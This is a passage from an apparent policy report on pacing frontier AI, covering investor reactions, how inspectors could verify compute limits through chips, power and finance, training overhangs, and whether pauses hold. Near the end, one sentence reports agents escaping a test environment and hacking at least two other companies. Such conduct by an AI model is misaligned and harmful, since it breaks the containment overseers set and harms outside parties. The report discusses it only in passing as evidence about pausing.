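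This lever is weakest where the state funds AI. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, China has put more than $150 billion into AI since 2014 and added a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. Gulf governments can also invest for reasons other than profit. If private investors lost confidence, American labs would slow down more than Chinese ones. At present that would narrow the American lead only gradually, because chips rather than money hold Chinese labs back.

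### How investors reacted to pacing

Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to slow the pace of frontier development, and the reaction gives some evidence on whether investors punish restraint. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq fell 147 points on September 14, after the companies' executives called for a slowdown. That was only about half a percent, and other news also moves an index on any given day. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the pledges worried some startup customers.

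The share sale is better evidence. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion (杨, in *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因，呼吁全球暂缓前沿AI研发*). After its first day of trading it was worth $1.75 trillion, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNBC that day that pacing was like driving at 90 miles an hour in a car that could do 200 (Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). The shares then fell, which reports blamed on high valuations, competition and the weak technology market. The sale also failed to revive enthusiasm for the sector (Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*).

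Investors were willing to buy shares in a company that promised to slow down, but they may not have expected it to do so. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic's revenue was also growing so fast that a modest delay would have been hard to see in the share price. Investors' patience will be tested more when a lab misses a revenue forecast because it held back a finished model while a competitor released one.

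## Checking limits by watching chips, power and money

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to slow down, but a rival has little reason to do the same unless someone can check that they kept the promise. To check a limit on compute, an inspector has to find out how much compute an actor has, where it is and what it is used for. Chip records are the best evidence of how much there is, and signs of electricity use are the best evidence of where it is. Tracking money shows who is behind a project, often before construction starts, but none of the three methods shows what a computation is for.

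| | Chips | Power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | How much compute exists and who bought it | Where large sites are, how big they are and when they start running | Who is paying, and how much they have committed |
| Who can see it now | Makers, sellers and customs officers; others can only estimate | Anyone with satellite images; utilities and permit offices see more | Lenders and auditors; the public, for listed companies |
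| How early | Months before the chips run | One to three years before, from permits, cleared land and turbine orders | Up to several years before, from long-term commitments |
| What it misses | Where chips go after resale | Chip type, tenants and small sites | Location, small sites and much state-funded work |

### Chips

The best count of chips would come from the companies that make them. So few companies make advanced processors and memory that an inspector with access to their records could count the world's new AI chips. No outside inspector has that access, and exact sales figures are often not public (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*), so outsiders rely on estimates like Epoch AI's.

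*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses those estimates to see how many chips outsiders can already trace. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI could link 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s' worth of chips would need about 1 GW of power. Any one hidden cluster is probably far smaller, since smuggled chips could make up much of the million and they went to many buyers.

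A registry would replace the estimates with records. Each chip would get an identifier at the factory, and its owners would have to report every sale and move. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use, and put a chip registry in the group that needs engineering work but no new research. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. The earlier the registry started, the fewer untracked chips there would be at that point. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a registry that began that January would have covered about two thirds of it by December.

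Software can also check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is at most 300 km away and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks also add delays. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security hardware that could sign the answers.

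An H100 also records its own operations, memory use and power draw. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and they have little protection against tampering by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, which would then take another four years to reach enough of the world's chips.

### Power

Satellite images are the most useful evidence an outsider can collect without help from the company or government being watched. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers start from news, company announcements and databases, then search satellite images for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation.

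In November 2025, Epoch AI was tracking 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44 percent of the compute. On December 3 the estimated share was 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. A small research institute roughly tripled its coverage in a year, so much of the remaining compute is probably missing because nobody has looked for it yet. Most of the sites are in the United States, but the method also works in places an American inspector couldn't visit.

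Epoch AI estimates the size of a site by counting its cooling units:

power used by computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for other sources of heat

The estimate should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. A site that appears to use 1 GW therefore probably uses between 0.7 and 1.4 GW, and an inspector could not prove from images alone that it had exceeded a 1 GW limit by 20 percent. Some errors are larger. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and at first estimated 1.5 GW, which is implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

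Permits help to correct these errors. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes finding 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project, under the name Longhorn Data Center, in a Texas permit database. Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power per building at the Abilene site, based on different kinds of evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. But governments differ in what they publish, so an inspector who relies on permits will know much more about Texas than about most other places.

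Satellite images can in turn correct the paperwork. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's site in Memphis with the companies' announcements. Neither site matched what had been announced. The study concludes that official timelines and permits are not enough on their own to track construction.

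Ordinary satellite images show when a data center has a roof, but heat images are often needed to show when the chips inside start working. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that heat images often show a site starting up days or weeks before any public announcement. SatVu sells these images, so it has an interest in the claim, although a large data center can hardly run without giving off heat. Its images have a resolution of 3.5 meters, and DataCentreNews UK reports that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day.

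Turbine orders give the earliest warning, because delivery takes years. But an order doesn't always show what the power is for, and developers can use smaller generators instead.

Even a perfect measurement of a data center's power leaves its amount of compute uncertain, because some chips do more work per watt than others. Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a data center contains from what its owner is believed to have bought, and it often can't tell which company rents them. Epoch AI's *Data centers* reports that sites typically average only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, so an electricity bill tends to understate a site's size.

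### Why a gigawatt is easy to find and ten megawatts is not

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat that must be removed from the building. Epoch AI estimates that one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has about 210 MW of cooling capacity in seven towers, or 30 MW each. Each tower has two fans 5.5 meters across. With the same equipment, a 1 GW site would need about 33 towers, and a 10 MW site would need a third of one tower's capacity.

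| | 1 GW site | 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| B200 chips it can run | 400,000 | 4,000 |
| Cooling towers like Google's | About 33 | A third of one |
| Cost, at Epoch AI's $30 billion per GW | $30 billion | $300 million |
| Equivalent in Amazon's planned 2026 spending | 50 days | Half a day |
| Data centers at least this large | Very few | 335 to 1,325 in a 2023 estimate |

A 1 GW site is conspicuous in all of these ways. A 10 MW site is harder to find, because an inspector has to pick it out from hundreds of similar ones, and its cost could go unnoticed in the accounts of a large company or a defense ministry. A steady 10 MW load on the grid isn't unusual either, and to a utility it could look much like a cryptocurrency mine, smelter, chip factory or large hospital.

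The main published test of how small a data center satellites can find used a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. They conclude that satellites reliably find sites down to about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, and do much worse below that. But the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show where in that range the method starts to fail. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

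The method works less well for smaller data centers because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a row of cooling towers stands out because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have any. A 1 MW data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and at 100 kW the cooling looks like ordinary air conditioning.

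Inspectors would also have far more buildings to check. The 2023 estimate in the table also put the number of data centers above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000. If inspectors could visit 500 sites a year, they would need 20 to 60 years to check them all, compared with less than three years for those above 10 MW.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, is more optimistic. It expects inspectors to find sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily. It says the difficulty is unclear for sites with 1,000, and expects detection to be hard only below about 100. This is partly because the draft assumes national authorities will use their legal powers to help international inspectors, while Clymer's classifier had only pictures. A government that wanted to hide a site would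 not provide that help.

### Which limits this can check

We can calculate the smallest site that could break a given limit on training from the earlier estimate that 750 H100s can do about 10²⁵ operations in a year. With newer chips, one H100's worth of compute uses about 1 kW of power, including cooling.

| Limit on a single training run | H100-equivalents needed to exceed it in a year | Power |
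|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 75 | 75 kW |
| 10²⁵ operations | 750 | 0.75 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 7,500 | 7.5 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations | 75,000 | 75 MW |

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁵, and two other plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it at 10²⁷. Satellites could probably find a site capable of exceeding 10²⁷ operations within a year. To enforce the two lower limits, inspectors would need chip records and help inside the country. The draft treaty would therefore require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips.

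Compute limits become harder to enforce as algorithms improve. Developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a limit meant to prevent a particular capability has to fall. If it falls far enough, sites too small to find will be able to break it. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of enforcement, which are keeping new chips in monitored sites and keeping those sites within the rules.

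A developer could also divide a large run among many small sites. Suppose it replaces a 1 GW site with 100 sites of 10 MW, and inspectors have an independent 5 percent chance of finding each one in a year. The probability that they find at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. With ten sites, enough for 100 MW, it is 40 percent. Splitting therefore offers little protection to a developer that needs 1 GW, but considerably more to one that needs 100 MW. The calculation overstates the inspectors' advantage in one respect, since finding one site doesn't necessarily lead them to the others.

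Distance used to be a strong obstacle to splitting a training run across sites, but it is becoming less of one. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes work at Google DeepMind that made training across separate data centers use network capacity about 100 times more efficiently. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. A limit on the size of each site would miss a run split this way, so the rule has to add up all the compute an actor uses, wherever it is.

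### Money

Financial documents can reveal a project before there is anything to photograph. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed commitments to buy cloud computing, most of which it has not yet used. Cleanview calls the filings of smaller cloud companies a "goldmine" because they often state a site's exact capacity. Debt documents can also link a building to the company that depends on it. Alibaba's reported loan was one of the clues about Megaspeed.

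Governments can look for hidden projects with the tools they already use against money laundering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies look for unusual purchases of chips, raw materials and data center components, and estimates that they could be ready to do this in less than a year. This approach seems plausible for a gigawatt data center, which costs tens of billions of dollars. It is less plausible for a 10 MW site bought with $300 million of public money, since a state can pay its own companies without a bank or investor asking questions.

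Public markets also reveal less about company finances than they seem to. Unlisted companies such as OpenAI don't have to publish accounts like Anthropic's, and even listed ones may owe more than their filings show. Spending figures are a poor guide to timing. For example, a commitment to spend $10 billion over five years doesn't show how many chips will be running next March.

### What a computation is for

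A cluster can train a frontier model one day and answer customers' questions the next, with the same chips and owner and a similar electricity bill. Outsiders learned from Anthropic's prospectus how much of its computing bill goes to research and new models, which satellite images could not have shown. Regular audits of how companies divide their compute could provide such information, but only for companies that declare all their compute.

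A cooperating operator can let software monitor how a job behaves. Ansari reports that classifiers based on power draw, network traffic and chip activity recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. When undeclared training is rare, most of the jobs flagged at that accuracy can still be false alarms. If 100 of the 10,000 jobs at a cloud company are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds of job, it flags 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so only about one flag in six is correct. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an operator who is trying to fool them.

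A second approach is to check a developer's own account of a training run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector then picks some intervals at random, repeats the training for those intervals on a cluster that both sides trust, and compares the results. This would expose a developer that misreported a training run, but would not reveal an undeclared one. No version is yet both provably secure and efficient enough for a frontier model.

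The most ambitious proposal is to build the checks into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would be a small "guarantee processor" sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. It would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, so it could certify how much compute a run used, confirm which data went into it, or block a job that broke an agreed rule. Opening the case would erase the processor's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

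Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how countries that distrust each other could trust such a device. They could design it together in the open, or each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor and the chip would work only if the two agreed. Inspectors would also watch production and take apart a random sample of finished devices:

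chance of catching a bad batch = 1 − (1 − share tested)^(number of bad devices)

If inspectors test one device in 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. By the same formula, the chance is over 99 percent for a batch of 5,000 but only about 10 percent for a batch of 100. Sampling therefore protects much better against secret frontier training, which needs thousands of chips, than against the theft of a finished model. Aarne and Petrie say such a theft might need just one compromised device.

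The chips that companies already own are a harder problem because they have no guarantee processor. If every new chip had one from today and the world's stock kept tripling each year, the old chips would be a ninth of the total after two years, but their number would fall only as they wore out. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners register these chips.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Ansari's ratings from April 2026 show how uneven progress has been. The table gives them in simplified form.

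| Method | Question it helps answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export records and trade statistics | How much compute, and where | In use |
| On-site inspection | All three | Usable now, with the host's permission |
| Cloud companies' billing records | How much, and by whom | In use for business purposes |
| Rough estimates from power use | Where, and how much | Usable now |
| Workload classifiers | What for | Usable now with a cooperative operator |
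| Chip registry and software location checks | How much, and where | Needs engineering |
| Secure metering on the chip | How much | Needs research |
| Proof of training and flexHEGs | What for | Needs research |
| Training that starts only if several governments sign | What for | Speculative |

The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are mostly among the least ready. Ansari estimates that the most important ones would take six to eight years or more to develop and deploy. By then, chipmaking may have spread to more companies and countries, making the new hardware harder to require. Ansari estimates that this spread would happen between about 2032 and 2036, so there is little time to spare even if work starts now. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, especially those that change the hardware, are not ready.

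On-site inspection is the main exception, because it is available now and useful for a treaty. An inspector in the building can count chips, read the operator's records and check for undeclared rooms. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors rely on the same principle when they seal equipment.

Because each method has gaps, most proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six largely independent layers. One consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. If each layer missed half of all violations and their failures were independent, all six would miss only one violation in 64. But the first three mostly help with chips that inspectors already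 know about. At a secret site, only the last three might work, and under the same assumptions they would miss one violation in eight. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on research itself, with a separate category for finding covert projects.

Deliberate concealment would have little effect on the count of new chips if inspectors are in the factories. A site of several hundred megawatts would still be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The easiest things to hide are chips that left the factory before any registry began, who really uses a site, and what a workload is for. Intelligence agencies and insiders may be able to uncover some of this, but public evidence doesn't show how often they would succeed.

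### When the visible input does not bind

Power is the easiest of the three inputs for an outsider to measure. It is also a good measure of Amazon's compute, whereas a count of Amazon's chips would include racks still in warehouses. For Chinese labs, chip counts are the better measure, and power would overstate their compute. Measuring any one input gives only an upper limit on an actor's compute, and that limit is close to the actual amount only if that input is the actor's bottleneck.

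In the earlier example, the United States and China each had power for 10 GW, but China had chips for only 2 GW. An observer who measured only power would wrongly conclude that the two countries could run equal amounts of compute. The mistake would be worse if some of China's chips came from Huawei, because Huawei's chips need much more electricity for the same work.

A treaty that capped each country at 10 GW of data center power would be fairly easy to check by satellite. It would immediately stop American growth, except from more efficient chips, but let China grow fivefold if it could get the chips. A cap on chips would restrain both countries more evenly, but inspectors would need access to factories, customs records and data centers that neither government has yet agreed to open.

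## What builds up when only one input is restricted

An overhang is a stock of unused inputs or ideas that allows a sudden jump in capability once a restriction ends. In the example where China has power for 10 GW but chips for only 2 GW, the empty sites are an overhang. Any rule that holds back one input while the others keep growing creates some overhang. How large it is, and how quickly someone could use it, depend mostly on which input the rule restricts.

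### What piles up in each case

| What the rule restricts | What builds up | How well it keeps | What slows the jump afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Chips | Badly | New lines and power plants arrive gradually |
| Chips | Powered sites and cash | Well | Chip deliveries |
| Capital | Ideas, and little hardware | Well | Suppliers have to expand again |
| Size of training runs | Chips, power and ideas | Well, since the chips earn money in the meantime | Very little |

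Chips are the worst of these things to stockpile. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that compute per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year, so a company that waits two years to buy gets about 1.7 times as much compute for the same money. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so a company that finally gets more power will want to use it for newer chips and may leave its stockpiled ones unused.

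Powered sites and cash last much longer. How fast the buyer can catch up depends on whether the missing chips already exist. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could be running in mainland data centers within weeks of a decision in Beijing. If the United States had stopped TSMC from making them, the sites would have to wait for new production.

A shortage of capital leaves the least hardware behind. Companies cancel orders and chipmakers put off new factories, so supply stays low for some time after investors return. Researchers keep having ideas, though, and can test many of them on the chips they already have.

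A cap on the size of training runs allows the largest buildup of other inputs. Companies would keep buying chips and power because customers pay for them, and they could switch those chips to training on the day the cap ended. The main obstacle would be taking the chips away from those customers.

### A two-year cap on training runs

Suppose a government caps the size of training runs for two years and restricts nothing else. A lab's compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for OpenAI in 2025, and its algorithms improve enough that each year it needs a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability.

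1. Compute: 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.8 times as much at the end of the cap.
2. Algorithms: 6 × 6 = 36 times as much from each unit of compute.
3. Together: 4.8 × 36, or about 170 times the effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods).

On the capability scale in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 170 is worth about 0.87 units. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was 0.56, and the best models had been gaining 0.55 a year. The lab would therefore make about a year and a half of normal progress in one jump, but it would not end up ahead of where it would have been without the cap.

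How much of the 170 arrives at once depends on what the cap measures. If it limits the number of operations in a run, the lab can still use its better methods in runs of the permitted size, so its models keep improving and only the 4.8 remains when the cap ends. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed, more than half the usual pace. A cap on capability, or a complete halt, also keeps the new methods out of use, so the whole 170 arrives at once when the restriction ends.

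In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. This is closer to the second kind of cap. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect it to leave somewhat less overhang than a cap on capability, because labs could still improve their models after pretraining.

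### Where the sixfold figure comes from

Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. They then fitted a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute with the same methods, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained at several sizes with one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

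The range around six is enormous, from 1 to 50, because the three families give very different values of k. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 family, which gives the highest rate, less than the other two. They also assume that new methods help equally at every scale. Over a two-year cap these differences compound:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute after two years, with compute growing 2.2 times a year |
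|---|---|
| None | 4.8 times |
| 3 times | 44 times |
| 6 times | About 170 times |
| 50 times | About 12,000 times |

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites other estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) give a much smaller figure in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the public recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes 3.7 times. Together, that is about 44 times in six years, or less than twofold a year. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about a millionth of a frontier run, and left out everything labs keep secret. Their result is more useful as evidence that an overhang would include a lot of carefully filtered data.

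Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has said that algorithmic progress dominated the recent growth in capabilities. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his claim about algorithmic progress if labs need compute mainly to find better algorithms.

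### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

Barnett looked up how much compute went into developing 36 of the innovations in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Some needed very little. The team that invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, ran its experiments on one machine with eight chips. Half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under either a cap of eight H100s or a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

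However, Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published. Failed experiments, and later tests of whether an idea still works in a large model, would add to the total. The compute used for a typical innovation was also growing by about 2.5 times a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes the opposite, that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting algorithmic research. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, algorithms and capabilities also improve half as fast. Its evidence is that capability rises steadily with training compute within two families of models. This supports the model's link between training compute and capability but does not test whether algorithmic research needs compute for experiments.

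Some historical evidence supports their view. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique saves 10 percent in a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. A lab that can't do large runs may discard such a technique.

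Estimates that count both labor and compute fall in between. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI models multiplied a lab's research labor by ten and its chips stayed the same, software would improve about 3.5 times as fast. If the lab instead lost three quarters of its research compute, software would improve about half as fast. Both estimates depend on exponents for labor and compute that are not well established. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labor can easily replace compute in one version of its model, but can hardly replace it at all in a version that accounts for the growing amount of compute needed for frontier-scale experiments. Which version is more accurate depends on how much labs can learn from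 small experiments.

This matters less for a cap on training runs, which doesn't restrict experiments and frees chips for them. A lab would mostly lose the chance to test its ideas at full scale. A limit on chips or capital slows the experiments too. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, halving the growth of compute would reduce the 170 to its square root, about 13.

### Why 170 is probably too high

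The other corrections concern hardware and money. If chips lose a fifth of their usefulness each year and the lab buys as many new ones as before, it has 4.2 times its original compute when the cap ends, instead of 4.8. The loss is small because most of its chips are new by then. Investment probably matters more. A lab that can't sell better models will find it harder to pay for more chips, and if its compute grows 1.8 times a year instead of 2.2, it ends with 3.2 times its original compute. With that growth and algorithms improving threefold a year, the total is about 30, not 170.

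Labs also scale up in steps. Epoch AI points out that it helps to see how an algorithm behaves at one size before starting a much larger run. A lab would probably need several runs over many months to use up its overhang.

This makes 170 an upper limit for the growth rates in the example, but those rates could be too low. If the lab's compute grew fourfold a year, the answer would be about 580. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing that fast, though spending also rises with prices and the number of customers.

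Algorithms may be speeding up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study of OpenAI's published figures by the evaluation group METR, reports that the loss, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. METR also found that Anthropic's capabilities improved about twice as fast over the past year as in the year before, mostly because its AI models now help with the research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) infers that Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times faster than before. A cap on capability would limit some of this, since the models doing the research would improve more slowly.

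### The case that a pause makes things worse

Sam Altman argued in 2023 that starting sooner would probably make the transition to very powerful AI slower, because fewer spare chips would have built up. On this view, a pause lets danger build up and makes it harder to handle. Without a pause, new capabilities arrive in fairly small steps, and people can study each model, find out how others misuse it and fix what it breaks before the next one arrives. After a pause, several of those steps come at once, and safety researchers have had no intermediate models to learn from.

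Larsen and colleagues warn that the overhang is also a risk before the pause ends, because someone could leak or steal the unused methods and give them to a developer outside the agreement. A company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly, which shortens its breakout time (how long it needs to get meaningfully ahead of those who keep to the limit).

Kaplan adds that limits on pretraining would give labs a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards, which brings its own alignment problems. Reinforcement learning can also add a great deal of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149.

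Larsen and colleagues accept the overhang problem but still support the limit. Their main reply is that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time the limit gained. For example, suppose a pause stops all progress for 24 months and the lab then makes three years' progress in the next 12. By month 36, it is where it would have been without the pause.

| When a capability would have arrived | When it arrives with the pause | Time gained |
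|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 26 | 20 months |
| Month 12 | Month 28 | 16 months |
| Month 24 | Month 32 | 8 months |
| Month 30 | Month 34 | 4 months |
| Month 36 | Month 36 | None |

If the first really dangerous capability was a year away, the pause gives everyone 16 more months to prepare for it. If it was two and a half years away, the pause gives them only four more months, and the capability arrives while progress is three times its normal speed. The overhang argument therefore applies most strongly to a pause that begins too early, or one that nobody uses to prepare. Larsen and colleagues think alignment and security are already inadequate, so they would not consider the pause too early.

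The table also assumes that the restriction ends all at once, but policymakers could lift it gradually. Suppose the cap on training runs rose fourfold a year after month 24, about as fast as the largest runs have grown since 2010. The lab's own compute would still be growing, so the cap would take about 2.6 years to catch up with it, and there would be no jump in compute. The lab could still apply all its accumulated algorithms to the first larger run it was allowed, so the cap might have to rise more slowly or be based on measured capability.

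A limit on purchases would avoid most of the hardware overhang, since a lab can't save up chips it couldn't buy. Ideas would still accumulate, but more slowly if research needs compute.

### What Chinese labs show about scarcity

Export controls are the closest thing to a test of whether a chip shortage speeds up work on efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that labs can come close to the frontier with limited hardware, and argues that models would keep improving even if the world's compute stopped growing. Barnett similarly concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in China, because Chinese labs already have enough chips for most of the experiments involved.

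The Chinese results are impressive given that China had only about 9 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's index gives the best Chinese models of 2025 about 145 points, against 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But the gap seems to have grown. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 139, only five weeks after OpenAI's o1 became the first American model to pass that level. OpenAI's o3 passed 145 in April, and no Chinese model had clearly done better by December, which put Chinese labs about eight months behind. The scores are uncertain by several points, so they are at best weak evidence that the gap grew.

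It is also hard to say how much of the Chinese success came from scarcity. Barnett found that DeepSeek had developed 5 of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, and other researchers had developed the rest. This probably overstates DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own work. Chinese labs can also train their models on the outputs of American ones, and about a third of their compute came from smuggled chips. Anthropic made most of its recent gains through algorithms while its spending on compute was growing quickly. Scarcity probably pushes researchers toward ideas that save chips, but there is little sign that it makes them find ideas faster.

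If the controls ended, the jump would come from filling the empty sites with chips. Chinese labs would already be using their efficient methods, so those would not be part of the overhang. Some methods designed for scarce chips might work less well on large clusters, and the labs would need time to find out which.

### How to limit an overhang

1. Restrict the stock as well as its use. If a lab's compute could grow only 1.3 times a year during a two-year cap, it would have 1.7 times as much at the end instead of 4.8. The limit would have to cover cloud companies too, because otherwise the chips would go to them and the lab could rent them on the day the cap ended. Customers would pay for this in scarcer and more expensive AI services.
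2. Slow the buildup of ideas, or at least guard them. Larsen and colleagues would limit research on pretraining algorithms along with the training itself. Nobody can count ideas, so the practical way to do this is to limit compute for research. Labs could also protect unused methods as carefully as they protect their models.
3. Publish the schedule for lifting the limit before it begins, with a test to pass at each stage. Pachocki's proposal works this way, since labs would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. If a lab fails the test, the next increase should wait.
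4. Redirect the capacity to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of each company's compute from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. The chips would still be there, and a lab could move them back within days, so companies should commit the capacity to customers under contracts that last well beyond the end of the cap.

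## Whether a pause or a slower pace could hold

An overhang builds only if a restriction lasts, and a pause might not last. A developer that stops training lets its rivals catch up, so each has a reason to wait for the others to stop first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training in July, after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A lab can pause for a few weeks, but whether it can pause for a year depends on how far ahead it is and on what limits the labs behind it.

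### How long a leader can slow down

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A slower pace uses up the same lead more gradually:

months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace)

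Here the lead is in months of normal progress, and each pace is a share of normal speed. With a six-month lead:

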